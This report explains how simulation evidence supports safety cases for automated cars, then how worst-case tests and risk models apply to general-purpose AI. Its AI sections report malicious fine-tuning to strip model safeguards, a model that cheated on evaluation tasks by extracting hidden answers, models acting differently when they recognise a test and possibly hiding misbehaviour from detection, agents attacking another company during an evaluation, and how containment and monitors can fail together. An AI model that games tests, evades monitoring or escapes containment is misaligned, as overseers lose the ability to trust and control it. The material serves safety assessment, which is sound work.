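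The other, V&V 40 from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers computer models of medical devices. Engineers first write down the question the model will help answer. They then judge how much the answer relies on the model rather than other evidence, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. These two judgements determine how rigorous the checks have to be. The EU regulation uses much the same two factors to decide which simulation tools need a full credibility assessment, which need one only if the assessor asks, and which need none.

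By this logic, severe inputs usually need the most rigorous checks, because there is less physical evidence to rely on instead and a wrong answer could do at least as much harm.

A safety case should report its simulation inputs even if the simulator has a high credibility rating. If an excellent simulator is run only at 7 m/s², a reviewer cannot tell from the results what happens at 4 m/s².

### Self-reported evidence and linked models

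Barbedienne and colleagues, from the French research institute IRT SystemX and companies including Renault and Stellantis, compared five ways of assessing a simulation's credibility. The five included NASA's standard, the EU regulation and IRT SystemX's own questionnaire. They object that credibility assessments rely largely on self-reported information that other people have few ways to verify, which is a serious weakness when a car manufacturer buys its models from suppliers.

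They also object that all five approaches were designed for single models. A driving simulation links models of sensors, software, brakes and tyres, often from different teams, and acceptable errors in each can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole. Suppose that in the nominal run of the braking example:

- the simulated sensors detect the pedestrian at 15 m, but the real ones do so at 13.8 m;
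- the simulated car responds in 0.5 s, but the real one takes 0.6 s;
- the simulated tyres allow 7 m/s², but the real ones allow 6.3 m/s².

The real car would still stop in time with any one or two of these errors. With all three, it needs 13.9 m to stop but has only 13.8 m, so it hits the pedestrian at 1.3 m/s.

Both objections apply to the EU regulation only in part. The authority has to carry out or witness physical tests of the car, so it doesn't depend entirely on the manufacturer's word. Manufacturers also have to pass uncertainty through the whole chain of models. But Part 4 lets them choose whether to validate the separate parts, the integrated system or some of each. A manufacturer that validated only the parts, and accepted errors as large as those above in each one, could miss the collision.

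### What to report

A developer could fill most of these gaps with a short report on each safety claim that relies on simulation. The table compares possible entries for this report with the EU rules. Entries marked "proposed" are ideas from researchers or engineering bodies. Entries marked "inferred" follow from the weaknesses already described, but Part 4 does not require them.

| Entry | What EU rules already require | What the report would add |
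|---|---|---|
| Nominal value, range and source of each input | Data behind the models; uncertainty of critical inputs and parameters | The same for every input that could change the verdict (inferred) |
| Value used in each run | A trace from each result to its settings | Nothing |
| Who chose the value, and when | Nothing specific | A name and a date (inferred) |
| Verdicts at nominal and severe values | An account of how the manufacturer selected nominal and critical scenarios | Common cases tested as well as challenging ones (proposed), with the verdicts side by side (inferred) |
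| Tipping values | Sensitivity of the output, but not of the verdict | The value at which each input changes the verdict (inferred) |
| Joint variation | All uncertainties passed through the simulation together | The combinations at which the verdict changes (inferred) |
| Excluded runs | Nothing specific | Their number, their verdicts and the rule for excluding them (inferred) |
| Runs outside the validated range | The scenarios used for validation and the limits of their parameters | A mark against each such run (inferred) |
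| Independent rerun | Runs that someone can repeat exactly; approval tests with values the authority chooses | Extra scenarios at the assessor's request (proposed); a rerun by another team (inferred) |

The date when the developer chose a range matters because a developer who already knows the tipping value can choose a range that excludes it. In the braking example, the verdict changes at 5.0 m/s² if the response time is nominal. A developer who has seen this could argue that 5.2 m/s² is the worst credible braking and report a pass. That figure might be right, but a reviewer who doesn't know when the developer chose it can't tell whether the result influenced the choice. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance for the same reason. The developer should be free to revise a range later, as long as the old range and the reason for the change stay on record.

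A rule for excluding runs should apply to passes as well as failures. Suppose 12 of 200 simulated runs end in a collision, and the developer removes 10 of the 12 because the pedestrian accelerated unrealistically fast. That leaves 2 collisions in 190 runs, or about 1 per cent. If the pedestrian also accelerated too fast in 90 of the runs that passed, the same rule should remove those, leaving 2 collisions in 100 runs, or 2 per cent. A reviewer can make this correction only if the developer reports all the excluded runs.

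The excluded runs also include crashes that a reference driver would have had. The report should state how many of these crashes there are and how many would count if the reference driver reacted faster.

### The report for one pedestrian

For the car travelling at 10 m/s, the entries on individual inputs might look like this. (The ranges and sources are invented.)

| Input | Nominal value | Range | Source of the range | Tipping value with other inputs nominal |
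|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.5 s | 0.3–1.0 s | Track runs, including low sun | 0.79 s |
| Braking | 7 m/s² | 4–8 m/s² | Brake tests on dry and wet asphalt | 5.0 m/s² |
| Distance at first detection | 15 m | 13–20 m | Sensor tests with a dummy | 12.1 m |
| Speed | 10 m/s | 9.5–10.5 m/s | Vehicle logs | 11.4 m/s |

Response time and braking each have a tipping value inside their range, so the developer's choice of either value can decide the verdict. The tipping values for distance and speed lie outside their ranges, so neither input can change the verdict alone, though they can in combination with other inputs. For example, a car that detects the pedestrian at 13 m stops if every other input is nominal, but not if it also takes 0.6 s to respond.

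Joint variation is easiest to report as a boundary. With the distance and speed at their nominal values, the car stops if the response time t and the braking a satisfy

t ≤ 1.5 − 5/a.

| Braking (m/s²) | Longest response time that still avoids a collision (s) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 |

On the wet road, the car would have to respond in half the nominal time. After a slow response of 1.0 s, it would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage even on dry asphalt. A developer would therefore have trouble making the wet, slow-response case safe through quicker software or better brakes alone. Driving more slowly would work, because at 7.6 m/s (27 km/h) the car stops within 15 m even with a response time of 1.0 s and braking of 4 m/s².

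A claim that includes the boundary no longer depends on which run the developer chose to show. "The simulated car stops if t is at most 1.5 − 5/a" is true in all four original runs, while "The car stops for a pedestrian 15 m ahead" is true in only one. People who disagree about severe inputs can then apply their own tests to the same result. A worst-case tester checks whether the worst credible values satisfy the condition, and a risk analyst estimates how often real encounters satisfy it. Someone who favours a reference driver compares the ADS's boundary with that of a careful human.

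How far to trust the boundary depends on the simulator's validated range. If engineers have compared the simulator with track measurements only down to 5.5 m/s², the wet-road run and the tipping value of 5.0 m/s² both lie outside that range. The tipping value is then a prediction, and it is a good place to start physical testing because a small model error there is enough to change the verdict.

### Who reruns the simulation

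Another team that reruns the simulation with the same simulator and settings should get the same verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the developer's record is incomplete or the simulation is unstable. The team can rerun a random sample instead of everything. If 5 per cent of the reported verdicts were wrong, a sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong verdict.

Repeating the runs doesn't reveal errors that the simulator makes every time. A second simulator with different models may reveal them, as a more realistic brake model did in the example with the 0.6 s build-up. If the two simulators give tipping values of 0.79 s and 0.69 s, the verdict at 0.75 s depends on the brake model. If the simulators agree, they may still share a mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence than a track test.

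The assessor should also choose some of the inputs, as the authority already does in EU approval tests. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering association's proposal for the UN rules, would let assessors identify scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) suggested clarifying that assessors can run their confirmatory tests virtually if the tests stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. For severe inputs outside that scope, the assessor would need to test on a track.

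### What the report costs

Finding tipping values one input at a time takes few simulation runs. If a run passes at 0.5 s and ends in a collision at 1.0 s, the developer runs the midpoint, keeps the half in which the result changes, and repeats. Six runs locate the tipping value to within 0.01 s. Twenty inputs would take 120 runs per scenario, or two hours at a minute each, and a script could repeat them after every software update.

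This shortcut can miss a failure that lies between two passes, like the collision at normal walking speed in the earlier crossing example. If a few evenly spaced runs reveal such a failure, the report should give both ends of the failing range. If the simulation involves chance, every step needs many runs, because the verdict depends on a failure rate instead of a single outcome.

Combinations of inputs take far more runs to test. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and tracing each pair's boundary with ten searches of six runs each would take 11,400 runs. Barbedienne and colleagues describe the Morris method, which finds the inputs worth pairing in fewer runs. The analyst picks several random combinations of input values as starting points and changes each input once from each starting point. With 20 starting points and 20 inputs, this takes 420 runs, while a full variance-based analysis with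 1,000 starting points would take about 22,000. An input whose effect varies a lot between starting points either interacts with other inputs or has a nonlinear effect, so the developer can first trace the boundaries of pairs that include such inputs.

The effort should also depend on the stakes, as it does under V&V 40. A developer might map the combinations of input values for a child crossing the road, but report only individual tipping values for a low-speed bump in a car park. Recording the names, dates and exclusions requires little more than a good log.

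### Keeping secrets

Manufacturers may object that detailed reports would help competitors, or lawyers suing over a crash. But most of what a reviewer needs is less sensitive than the software itself. For example, a tipping value of 0.79 s shows how the car performs, but not how its software recognises a pedestrian. The assessor could receive the full report, and the public version could give only the claim, the ranges, the tipping values and the number of excluded runs.

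Suppliers' models are harder to inspect. Barbedienne and colleagues note that companies often exchange compiled models, which others can run without seeing the supplier's know-how. An assessor can rerun such a model and change the inputs the supplier has exposed, but can't change a value fixed inside it. If the brake build-up time were one of those fixed values, the assessor and the car manufacturer might not know that the nominal verdict depended on it. Suppliers should therefore have to list their fixed values, at least for the assessor.

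In an October 2026 paper on approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, British officials listed withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the possible difficulties, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case can name the company responsible for each input, though it can't settle who is liable.

### Tuning to the published tests

Developers can tune their software to any test they know in advance. If they know that assessors use a pedestrian 15 m ahead and braking of 4 m/s², they can make the car pass there without making it safer at 14 m or at 4.5 m/s². Publishing tipping values makes this harder, because the values would show that a car tuned to one case fails close to it.

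Some tuning makes the car safer, such as when a developer sees that response time matters most and makes the software faster in every scenario. An assessor can distinguish this from tuning that only helps in the published cases by keeping some cases secret and comparing the results, much as Euro NCAP's random track checks do. Suppose the car passes 48 of 50 published cases but only 38 of 50 secret ones of similar difficulty. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the assessor should base the verdict on the secret cases and ask the developer to explain the difference.

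The assessor can use each set of secret cases only a few times. Each result gives the developer some information about the cases, and a developer who resubmits the software often enough can end up tuning it to them as well. New software versions therefore need new cases, drawn by the same rule so that results remain comparable.

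## Worst-case tests and risk models for general-purpose AI

The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants, may have to support a claim such as "releasing this model will not give much help to anyone planning a biological attack", rather than a claim about a physical quantity like braking distance. The inputs behind that claim describe an imagined attacker and how testers run and score the model.

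| Input | Mild choice | Severe choice |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | A novice typing questions | Specialists with millions of dollars to spend |
| Effort spent drawing out the model's abilities | One plain question | Further training, plus tools such as a web browser |
| Safeguards | On, as released | Removed |
| Attempts allowed | One | Hundreds |
| Doubtful runs | Count as failures | Count as successes |

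Counting a doubtful run as a success is the severe choice because it makes the model look more capable, and so more dangerous. A model judged harmless with every severe choice should also be judged harmless with the mild ones, just as a car that can stop in time on a wet road should also stop in time on a dry one.

Engineers who test cars know the physics of braking, can record how often roads are wet, and can repeat a track test the same afternoon. AI testers have very little of this. No formula predicts how much a model could help an attacker after further training. Nobody reliably knows how many people would attempt such an attack, or how many have tried and failed. Some physical tests are possible, but they can take months, and by then developers may have released better models.

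### Training a model to do harm

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it or see how people use it afterwards. Testing it only with its safeguards on is therefore of limited use, since an attacker can remove them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as they could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.)

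"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Like a worst credible braking value, this assumption is a judgement about how severe an input can realistically be.

The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers or actions the trainer wants. They rewarded compliance with unsafe requests until the model almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to answer specialist questions and use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

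Removing the safeguards could greatly change a result. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model scored above the level of human experts, which the researchers put at about 20 per cent. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI rates its models against the capability thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the next threshold, Critical, needs safeguards even during development.

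Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about level. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored lower than o3, and no model succeeded in the simulated computer networks without hints. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and concluded that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but did not substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached High, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

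The researchers fine-tuned only their own model. Other open models would probably have scored higher with the same fine-tuning, and gpt-oss would then have added even less. The claim that gpt-oss is below High has no similar margin of safety. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were limited and their tools basic, so a real attacker with better data or tools might get more out of the model. The claim also relies on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

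As the researchers themselves point out, comparing each new model with existing ones has a further weakness, because small steps can add up to a dangerous model. If each of ten releases were 5 per cent more capable than the best model before it, the last would be 63 per cent more capable than the best model before the series.

Wallace and colleagues tested some of their choices. For hacking, they tried training on worked examples and letting the model choose the best of several next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points, which is good evidence that the verdict did not depend on the method they chose.

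The number of attempts made more difference. By an estimate from a fitted curve, the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts unnoticed. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention, so a tester has to choose the number of attempts with a particular kind of attack in mind.

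### 153 novices in a laboratory

Most of these biology tests consist of written questions, and a model that answers them well may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

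Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models included o3, the comparison model for gpt-oss, and ran without their safety classifiers. This is evidence that high scores on written tests do not translate directly into laboratory success.

The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would need roughly 550 people.

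Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.6.

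The trial measured average novices, so it can't replace a worst-case test. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine, and a more determined user would presumably have got more help. In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

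The models are also old. Most dated from the first half of 2025, and participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. A car's track results also go out of date after a software update, but a track crew can repeat the tests in days.

### From test results to attacks per year

A quantitative risk model uses such evidence to estimate the expected number of harmful events. The simplest version multiplies three inputs: the number of people or groups who might attempt an attack, the chance that each tries in a given year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

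| Case | Actors | Yearly chance that each tries | Chance of success | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Success three times as likely | 1,000 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| All three inputs tripled | 3,000 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.27 |

The expected rate rises from one event per century to about one every four years. None of the three changes looks extreme for quantities that nobody has measured.

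Tripling all three inputs may be too pessimistic, though. Suppose the analyst is 95 per cent sure that each input is within a factor of three of its best estimate, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. There is then a 95 per cent chance that the result is within a factor of 6.7 of its best estimate, between 0.0015 and 0.067 events a year. If the errors are shared, 0.27 becomes plausible again. For example, a much-publicised attack could lead an analyst to raise all three estimates at once, and could also inspire more people to try.

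The percentage increase in risk from AI is easier to estimate than the total risk. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 and changes nothing else, it adds 40 per cent to the expected number of events, whatever the other two inputs are. A regulator deciding how much protection is worth paying for still needs the total, because a 40 per cent increase means 0.004 extra events a year in the top row of the table and 0.11 in the bottom row.

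The factor of 1.4 is also only a rough stand-in, since Hong and colleagues measured it for single tasks. If each of five tasks became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. Their estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.3, which shows no sign of such compounding, but its range was wide.

Published models divide an attack into more steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first models the risk without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. It then estimates how AI changes each part of the risk, using scores on hacking benchmarks to indicate what current AI can do. The parts form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Repeated random draws from the network give a range of results and show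 which factors contribute most to the uncertainty, much as a sensitivity analysis does for a car.

Many of the numbers have to come from experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) regards expert judgement as crucial where there are no historical data, but warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent and prominent failure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the Delphi technique, in which experts estimate separately, see one another's answers and revise their own. The technique can reduce the influence of one confident person but doesn't remove a mistake the whole group shares.

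The laboratory trial indicates how large such a mistake can be. Before the results were known, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks, nearly twice the actual share, and 27 per cent of the AI group, about five times the actual share. An analyst who had put these forecasts into a risk model would have overestimated the novices' skill and, probably, the help they got from AI. These forecasts covered one trial, so they don't show that experts always err on the severe side.

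### Scoring a model that cheats

Even after a test is over, the tester may have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

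| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all the estimates use the same runs of the model. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester leaves out the four tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent, so these tasks could be well beyond it, well within it or exactly at it.

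METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the wording of a task is another input.

How to count cheating depends partly on the claim. If the claim is that a model can't do a month of honest software work, a run in which it copied the answer is no evidence that it can. But finding a hole in the test environment is close to being able to break out of a restricted computer system, so if the claim is that a model can't do that, counting the run as a failure would hide the danger.

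METR instead used benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That seems reasonable, but a long-term trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, and the scores came from OpenAI, whose model was being evaluated.

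### When a model recognises the test

A language model can behave differently if something in its instructions or surroundings suggests a test, whereas a car's tyres grip a test track as they would any other road with the same surface. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, which makes it harder to assume that the model would act the same way in real use.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests. Testers would see harmful actions in only 0.1 per cent of runs, a tenth of the real rate. Normally, 3,000 runs without a harmful action would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. Here, only the 300 runs the model did not recognise as tests are informative, and at the same confidence they show only that the real rate is below 1 per cent. More runs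 would lower that limit only if the model still mistook some of them for real tasks.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look less safe than it is. If it treats a break-in as part of an exercise, it may attempt something it would refuse to do on a real company's network. Like a driving simulator, such a test can therefore give false confidence or false alarms, and testers may not know which of the two they have.

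METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol reassuring in one way, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

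### Safety cases for training

An AI model can do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety reasoning before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this document would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

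The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three kinds of safeguard that a case should cover:

- Alignment training, which aims to make the model act as its developers intend. Developers should remove flawed tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track how often models recognise tests.
- Containment, which keeps the model inside a restricted computer system. Developers should have models from current training runs look for gaps in it, and then close them.
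- Monitoring, which should catch harmful actions as they happen, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically if necessary.

Under the proposal described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a colleague who did not help write the case writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

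These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before each new stage for a model, from training to internal use to release.

As with the three sensors in BMW's example, confidence in such a case depends heavily on whether its safeguards fail together. If alignment, containment and monitoring each fail to stop one harmful action in ten, then between one in 1,000 (if failures are independent) and one in ten (if they always coincide) gets past all three. Shared failures are plausible because a model able to escape a restricted system may also be better at getting past a monitor. OpenAI already has its strongest models try to break out of its training systems, so it could count how often the monitors miss the attempts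 that succeed. If they missed half, the monitors' miss rate when containment had already failed would be five times the assumed one in ten.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI also wants companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability. OpenAI would base these levels on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations at each step.

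A model's perplexity depends on how its developer divides the text into steps. Suppose two models predict a whole text equally well, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 130. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has a perplexity of 5.9, so a limit of 8 would separate two equally good models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because those figures come from the company's internal code.

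Research on how to judge these cases is still young, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". Under OpenAI's guidelines, confidence depends on the judgement of the dissenting colleague and the senior reviewers, who all work for the company. Auditors would have enough access to check the case, but that access wouldn't guarantee an independent review. For example, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
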